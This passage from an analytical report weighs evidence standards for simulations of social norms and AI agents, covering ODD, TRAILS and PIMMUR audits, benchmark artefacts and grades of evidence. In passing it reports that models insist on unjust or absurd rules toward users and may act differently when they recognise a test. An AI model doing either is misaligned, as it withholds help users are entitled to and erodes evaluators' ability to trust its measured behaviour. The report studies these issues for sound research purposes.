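Nobody has simulated claim (c), but a calculation with the 2018 model suggests how the harm could arise. Take a group of 100 people in which 60 punish every violation and nine in ten interactions involve a silly rule. Now add 30 AI agents that always enforce important rules and never enforce silly ones. The share of members who would punish a serious violation rises from 60% to 90 in 130, or 69%. For silly rules it falls to 60 in 130, or 46%. A member who doesn't separate the two kinds of rule would find its partners willing to punish in

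$$0.1\times69\%+0.9\times46\%\approx48\%$$

of its interactions. In that model, membership is worth having only if the figure is above 50%, so people would start to leave a group whose important rules were better enforced than before.

The members in this example mistakenly treat a machine's indifference to the dress code as a sign of how their neighbours feel, and the dress code as a sign of how the group deals with theft. Real people may make neither mistake. A pedestrian who sees a self-driving car fail to nod in thanks probably learns something about the car but nothing about the neighbours. Claim (c) depends on how people interpret machines, and a simulation whose members cannot tell machines from neighbours cannot settle that.

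There are also doubts about how AI agents would behave. Lazar's results suggest that many current models are more likely to insist on an absurd rule than to ignore it, at least when told the rule. The NormGym results suggest that they would often break unwritten local customs out of ignorance. Developers could reasonably make agents respect harmless customs out of courtesy. But in the 2018 study, silly rules also made stable groups shrink when signalling was burdensome, so an agent that upheld every custom would not always help.

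### Does trained behaviour carry over?

All three claims assume that an agent which behaves well in training or in a test will do so elsewhere. Trained behavior can also carry over to situations where nobody wants it. Lazar and colleagues argue that models insist on unjust or absurd rules because developers trained them to obey the rules that apply to them, and that this obedience carried over into how they treat users. An agent trained to follow a café's customs might likewise hold customers to them.

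Good behaviour may not carry over to situations that training did not cover. According to Lazar, Anthropic tries to give its models a stable character partly because people expect a character to hold up in such situations. To test how coherent models' values are, Lazar and two colleagues wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement that should become steadily more attractive. A ladder might run from saving one person to saving a thousand. They had models choose between each version and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. A coherent model should choose the higher versions more often. A base model, which had not yet had its later training, scored 10% on this measure, while the best models scored between 70% and 80%.

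Models were more coherent on subjects close to their alignment training than on those further away. Lazar suspects that in unfamiliar situations the trained character may give way to the base model's jumbled preferences, but has not tested this. If this is right, a model's good behaviour would be least dependable in settings like an unfamiliar community with odd rules.

### Simulate, or test the real thing?

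For some questions there is no good alternative to simulation. Large groups of interacting AI agents are new, so there is little history to learn from. Experiments on whole societies are slow, and many would be unethical. To test whether silly rules help villages through a scare, researchers would have to spread false rumours in some villages and abolish customs in others. Kuorikoski and colleagues think robustness analysis is useful precisely where it isn't feasible to test a causal claim directly.

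But the argument from necessity is much stronger for human groups than for AI agents. Nobody can rerun the last ten years of a village, whereas a developer can copy an AI agent, put it in the same situation 1,000 times and change one sentence of its instructions. Testing GPT-5.2 directly is therefore a better way to learn how it will treat a partner than simulating a toy agent whose only settings are boldness and vengefulness. Such a simulation would not have revealed that GPT-5.2 cooperates far less when its instructions come as a bullet list.

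Direct tests produce artefacts too. The MoReBench benchmark scored models' moral reasoning against criteria that philosophers had written, and the best models got about 60% to 70%. Lazar and a colleague suspected the comparison was unfair because the philosophers and the models had answered different prompts. When they gave models the philosophers' task of writing the criteria, scores rose as high as 89%. Lazar also points out that whoever reduces a real situation to a short text has already noticed most of what matters in it. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently than it would in use.

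Testing agents one at a time also misses what happens between them. Flint and colleagues found that individual preferences did not reliably predict which word a group would settle on. Researchers therefore have to test groups of the actual models, with the instructions and number of agents that a company plans to use. This may be too expensive for very large groups. As a reasonable compromise, researchers can then use a simplified simulation that they have checked against smaller real groups, as Flint's team did.

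Neither method can show how people will respond to AI agents. A toy model can at least show what to measure, as the calculation for claim (c) does. Researchers could place people in a group with a few machines that ignore its dress code but report theft, and ask the people how likely their human neighbours are to punish a thief. If the answers were the same as in a group without machines, claim (c) would be much weaker.

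## What standards should a simulation meet before it informs an alignment argument?

The evidence a simulation needs depends on what people want to conclude from it. Shared code and many runs may be enough to show that silly rules can help a simulated group. But before building AI agents that punish rule-breakers, a developer should have predictions from the simulation that held up in tests on real agents. Modellers in several fields have written standards that cover most of these requirements, though none wrote them for alignment.

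### Describing the model

The ODD protocol is a standard format for describing agent-based models in plain language. Its name stands for "Overview, Design concepts, Details". Ecologists introduced it in 2006, and Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020), in *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models*, updated it for the second time. A description has seven parts:

1. the model's purpose, and the patterns by which to judge it;
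2. the agents and other entities, the variables that describe them, and the scales of time and space;
3. what happens in each step, and in what order;
4. the design concepts, including which behaviours the modeller imposed and which arise from the agents' own decisions;
5. the starting state;
6. any outside data that the model uses;
7. the details of every process.

A complete seventh part of an ODD description would have told readers how Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod's tag model treated equal scores. The protocol would probably not have revealed the extra rule in Macy and Sato's program, because they seem not to have known about it. Grimm and colleagues recognise this problem and offer the motto "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does". They admit that some ODD descriptions are too sloppy or incomplete to rebuild the model from. Full descriptions often run to five or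 ten pages and end up in supplements, where reviewers may not read them carefully. By 2019, the share of agent-based modelling papers that used the protocol had grown significantly only in the life sciences.

### Testing the model

A complete description of a simulation doesn't show whether its result is robust. Galan and Izquierdo drew four lessons from rebuilding Axelrod's metanorms model. Modellers should run a simulation many times and for long periods, explore its parameters thoroughly, add mathematical analysis, and remember that a program is only one version of the idea behind it. The mathematics proved useful in their own work, where equations suggested that a higher reward for defecting would help the norm and simulation then confirmed it. The last lesson is the most demanding, because a conclusion about metanorms in general has to hold in every program that expresses the idea equally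 well. Axelrod's conclusion did not hold under a different way of copying successful agents.

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning have found similar problems. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, reviewed 75 papers on agents that learn to cooperate. A third of the papers gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Roughly 40% of those from 2021 had no ablation study, in which researchers remove one component of a method to see whether it matters. Papers also reported different scores for the QMIX algorithm on the same task, even when the task version and training length were the same.

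Gorsane and colleagues also showed that the choice of tests can change a conclusion. In the original data from 14 maps of a StarCraft combat game, the QMIX algorithm clearly beat VDN. On only six of those maps, a typical number for a paper, the two performed equally well and VDN learned faster. They recommend that researchers release their code, run ablations, report uncertainty and agree on a fixed set of tasks. For norm simulations, this would mean testing a claim in several games chosen beforehand, whereas the evidence that silly rules help agents practise punishment comes from a single berry game.

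Later work suggests the problems have continued. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) found that leading methods can do worse than standard baselines when tested on a wider range of tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, still calls evaluation "fragile", since a method can look strong because of a particular map, number of agents, reward design or seed.

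Most of these standards are for agents that share a goal, whereas the agents in norm simulations have partly conflicting interests. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a platform for such mixed cases, proposes tests that take little effort to run before making any claim. One checks whether results fall into two clusters. This would suit the donor game, where an average hides the difference between Claude's successful and failed runs. Another marks results that a limit has cut off, such as Axelrod's metanorm runs, which stopped with the norm still in place.

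*Rollout Cards* (2026) proposes that researchers publish the full record of what their agents did, together with the rules for scoring it. Its audit of 50 popular code repositories found 37 discrepancies in how results were reported. Applying different scoring rules to the same records could change which model scored higher.

### Auditing language model simulations

TRAILS, the audit scheme that Ye and colleagues propose, lists 13 kinds of choice that a researcher could vary in a language model simulation. Five of them change only how the prompt presents the simulation, such as its layout or the order of instructions. The other eight change the simulation itself, at three levels:

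- the agents, including the underlying model and their goals, reasoning and memory;
- their interaction, including who meets whom, what they can see and do, and any interventions;
- the whole system, including the network, the institutions and the make-up of the population.

The required checks depend on the claim. An exploratory probe should at least not depend on a single prompt, seed or model. A claim about a mechanism needs tests across agents, memory, interaction, environment and measurement. A policy claim needs the strictest audit, because readers may mistake simulated effects for reliable forecasts. Ye and colleagues also ask for more evidence when a simulation is open-ended or when a wrong answer could do a lot of harm.

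The "Social Simulation Audit Card" has five steps. Researchers state the claim, choose which changes to test, register the plan before seeing results, report the size of each effect, and then limit the claim accordingly. They also decide whether each change matters to the theory. Linking more like-minded people in a social network is a real difference between societies, so if this changes the outcome, the claim should be limited to certain networks. Turning a paragraph into bullet points is not such a difference, so a large effect shows that the result depends on the implementation.

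This distinction is useful, but researchers apply it to their own work, so someone whose result disappears under a different prompt could declare the wording relevant to the theory and keep a narrower claim. Registering the plan first makes this harder. The card also lets researchers decide how large a change is acceptable. Ye and colleagues say their own case studies were not preregistered and were not exhaustive audits.

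*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) sets out six requirements for language model simulations used to make claims about human society. Agents should have varied profiles, interact with each other and remember what happened. Their instructions should not push them towards the expected result, and they should not be able to guess the experiment's purpose. Researchers should compare the results with data on people rather than only with another model.

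The September 2026 version applies these principles to 576 studies. Of these, 91.1% violated at least one principle, and only 14 studies met all six. Among studies of social norms and sanctioning that gave enough information, about 8% met the requirement for human data. When shown only a study's instructions, six leading models identified its purpose in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% for older models in a pilot with 39 papers. The two samples differ, but contamination may well get worse as models improve.

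The same paper reports five reproductions, and in most of them the original effect shrank or disappeared. In a simulation of fake news, the share of agents that believed the news fell from 56% to 33% when the researchers deleted a prompt instruction telling agents to show confirmation bias. In another simulation, agents had arranged their friendships as a well-known theory predicts, for example by treating a friend's enemy as an enemy. In a redesigned version, the share of groups that fitted the theory fell from 61% to 34%. Hiding the theory from the agents had the largest effect, while letting them talk to each other made almost no difference by itself.

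One of the five results, on how social networks grow, held up when its study was redesigned. Some of the redesigns changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change caused a difference. Language models also judged whether each study's instructions were too leading, and they agreed only moderately with human judges. The figures are therefore better evidence that the problem is widespread than of its exact size.

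The principles explicitly exclude studies of how groups of machines behave. This exception makes sense because a company may use 1,000 identical agents with instructions to maximise profit, and giving them varied personalities would make a simulation of that company less realistic. An argument about AI agents in human groups involves claims about both machines and people, so it needs tests of the actual agents as well as data on people.

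### To show that something is possible

These standards suggest three grades of evidence, each including the requirements of the one before. The first is for claims that a result can happen under stated conditions. It requires shared code, many runs and a plain list of what the designers built in.

Researchers should publish their simulation code. Shared code would have revealed Macy and Sato's extra rule years earlier. It would also help with the 2018 silly rules study, whose printed formulas don't match its list of steps. Researchers should also publish the records of their runs so that others can check the scoring.

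A simple calculation shows why five runs are too few. If a norm collapses in a share $f$ of all runs, the chance of seeing no collapse in $n$ runs is $(1-f)^n$. The largest $f$ that would still produce such a lucky series at least 5% of the time is

$$f=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

All five of Axelrod's metanorm runs succeeded, but with so few runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 45%. With 100 runs and no failures, it would be 3%. The runs also have to be long enough, because even 1,000 runs of 100 generations would have missed the norm's later collapse.

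The list of built-in features helps keep readers from mistaking an assumption for a finding. For the fake news simulation, the list would include confirmation bias, which the agents then appeared to develop. For the berry game, it would include the reward for punishing, so readers would be less likely to cite the game as evidence that agents start to punish on their own.

### To support a mechanism

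The second grade is for claims about why a result occurs. Someone outside the original team should rebuild the model from its description before comparing the two programs, because a team that starts from the original code may copy its mistakes. Edmonds and Hales discovered the importance of ties in the tag model by rebuilding it from its description.

Researchers should also test variants of the simulation that fit the theory equally well. Such tests would have shown that the metanorm result depends on the rule for copying successful agents, and that the grid model depends on simultaneous updating. For language models, the variants should include different prompt layouts and several model families.

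The next requirement is to remove the supposed cause and check whether the result disappears. Edmonds and Hales did this in the tag model by fixing tolerance at zero, which ruled out tolerance as the cause. Anagnou and Salge use the same idea in their second test for norms. In the donor game, the equivalent would be to choose survivors at random.

Language model simulations also need a contamination check. Changing the payoffs so that the familiar answer loses points, as Bin Tareaf did, is more reliable than asking a model whether it recognises the experiment.

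### To recommend a design for AI systems

The third grade is for advice to developers. Before giving it, researchers should write down a prediction and test it on agents and settings that they didn't use to build the model. If researchers had tested the convention model of female genital cutting this way earlier, aid agencies might have redirected some of the money they spent on programmes based on it.

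A simulation should use the models, instructions and group sizes that the developer plans to use, because a result for one model may not hold for another. For example, the effect of prompt layout differed between DeepSeek and GPT-5.2. The developer should repeat the simulation after replacing the model.

If the claim is about people, the results should also match human data. Checking this would have shown that the simulations predicting high cooperation on fixed networks were wrong. Researchers should compare how behaviour changes over time as well as its starting level, because most of the language models in Bin Tareaf's study matched people only at the start of the public goods game.

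### Five simulations against the requirements

In the table, "met" means that someone has run the check and the result passed. "Unmet" means that the result failed or that nobody appears to have run the check. The marks reflect the evidence as of late 2026, including later work by other teams.

| Requirement | Axelrod's metanorms | Silly rules, 2018 study | Silly rules, berry game | Naming game | Donor game |
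|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared code | Partly met: code for a 2005 rebuild is public | Unknown: availability unclear | Partly met: learning records are public | Met: critics have examined the code | Unknown: availability unclear |
| Many runs | Partly met: the norm lasts 100 generations in nearly all of 1,000 runs, but usually not a million | Met: 1,000 groups per setting in the stable case | Partly met: 15 populations per taboo condition | Met: 40 runs per model with two letters | Unmet: five runs per model |
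| List of what was built in | Partly met: payoffs stated, tie rule missing | Partly met: unclear when punishers lose points | Met: fixed taboos and reward for punishing acknowledged | Met: the prompt states the payoffs | Met: goal and survival rule stated |
| Independent rebuild | Met for short runs: several teams found the norm again | Unmet: none known | Unmet: none known | Partly met: conventions formed in ten of Bin Tareaf's 12 models | Unmet: no direct rerun known |
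| Plausible variants | Unmet: smaller metanorm payoffs reverse the result | Partly met: signalling cost varied, but not uneven enforcement | Unknown: effect of a smaller reward for punishing unclear | Partly met: conventions survive most changes, tipping points vary widely | Partly met: model ranking survives other donation values, but shorter histories weaken cooperation |
| Supposed cause removed | Met: without metanorms, the norm collapses | Met: with fewer silly rules, fewer groups survive a scare | Met: without the silly rule, agents learn more slowly | Partly met: the bias needs memory, but conventions form even when mismatches pay | Unmet: no test with random survivors |
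| Contamination check | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Partly met: random names rule out a remembered outcome, not a learned strategy | Unknown: no test with changed incentives known |
| Advance predictions on new agents and settings | Unmet: none known | Unmet: none known | Unmet: none known | Partly met: tables of individual choices matched three running groups, but used the same models | Unmet: none known, and all three models are outdated |
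| Comparison with people | Unknown: researchers doubt that people punish bystanders severely | Unmet: an ethnography illustrates the idea but doesn't test it | Unmet: unclear whether people transfer enforcement between norms | Not needed for claims about AI; most tipping points miss the human range | Not needed for claims about AI |

None of the five provides enough evidence to support a recommendation for AI design. The naming game comes closest, but its evidence mainly supports the modest claim that language model agents can settle on a shared name.

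Adding up the marks would be misleading, because a model that nobody has examined has had few chances to fail. Axelrod's metanorms model is marked "unmet" on variants because researchers tried several and the norm collapsed, while the silly rules studies are marked "unmet" on rebuilding because nobody seems to have tried to rebuild them. A reader therefore knows much more about when the metanorm result holds than about when either silly rules result does.

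Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. The 2018 silly rules model has only 100 agents and a few rules, so one researcher could rebuild it with each version of the signalling loss. The donor game needs more runs and a control group in which survivors are chosen at random. Testing whether people who enforce a dress code also enforce rules against theft would take much longer, but it is more important for claims about human groups.

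### When is an audit finished?

A critic can always ask for one more variant of a simulation. If each of the 13 kinds of choice in TRAILS had three options, there would be about 1.6 million combinations, and testing each one 30 times would take about 48 million runs. Changing one choice at a time would take only 810 runs, but it would miss effects that appear only when two choices change together.

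More tests also produce more false alarms. If 20 harmless variants each have a 5% chance of producing a significant difference by luck, the chance that at least one will is 64%. Someone who wants to reject a simulation could therefore keep testing until something appeared to fail.

Researchers can manage both problems by deciding beforehand which variants to test and how large a change would count against the claim. For the 2018 study, they might require silly rules to raise the survival of groups during a scare by at least ten percentage points in every variant. A small difference would then not matter, even if it were statistically significant. Ye and colleagues suggest starting with the choices closest to the claimed mechanism, testing a meaningful range for each, and using several model families before making claims about language models in general. They also want researchers to list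 what they left untested so that others can test it.

Such a plan can still miss the one assumption that matters. Critics should be free to test other assumptions afterwards, but they should have to explain why a new variant fits the theory as well as the original does. Dividing the metanorm payoffs by ten meets that requirement, because people seldom punish a bystander as harshly as an offender.

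### Would strict rules stifle early work?

If every new model needed an independent rebuild and a human experiment, few people would publish one. Schelling's influential segregation model could not have met most of the requirements above. Researchers can still try and publish such models under these grades, which limit only what they may conclude. A student with an unusual idea about metanorms needs to meet only the first grade to report that it works in a program.

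A related objection is that language model simulations should only generate hypotheses, because their agents aren't human. Ye and colleagues reply that researchers already use such simulations to test policies in public health and on online platforms, though they accept that the results are weaker evidence than experiments with people. The objection has much less force for claims about AI agents themselves, since a test can use the same models that a company intends to deploy.

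Checklists can also become a formality. Authors may fill in all seven parts of an ODD description and still leave out the rule that matters. The requirements for rebuilding and for advance predictions are harder to treat as a formality, because each can produce a result the authors don't want. If journals or funders can insist on only a few requirements, these two would be good choices.

### What if a decision cannot wait?

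Developers release new agents all the time, and with each release they decide, deliberately or not, whether the agents follow local customs or punish people who break rules. Waiting for perfect evidence would leave those choices to habit or chance. Weak evidence can reasonably guide a decision if a mistake would do little harm.

Suppose a measure brings a benefit $B$ if a claim is true and does harm $H$ if it is false. Acting is worthwhile when

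$$pB>(1-p)H,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the claim is true. In the earlier invented example, a simulation without audits left a reader 36% confident that silly rules help real groups, and one that survived audits left the reader 66% confident. At 36%, the benefit has to be about 1.8 times as large as the harm. At 66%, about half as large is enough.

A company could therefore tell its agents to respect harmless customs on fairly weak evidence, since it loses little if they prove useless and can change the instruction the next day. Before letting agents cut off suppliers on their own judgement, it should wait for the third grade of evidence or run a small trial in which a person approves each refusal to trade. An update can't restore a supplier that goes bankrupt after a false accusation.
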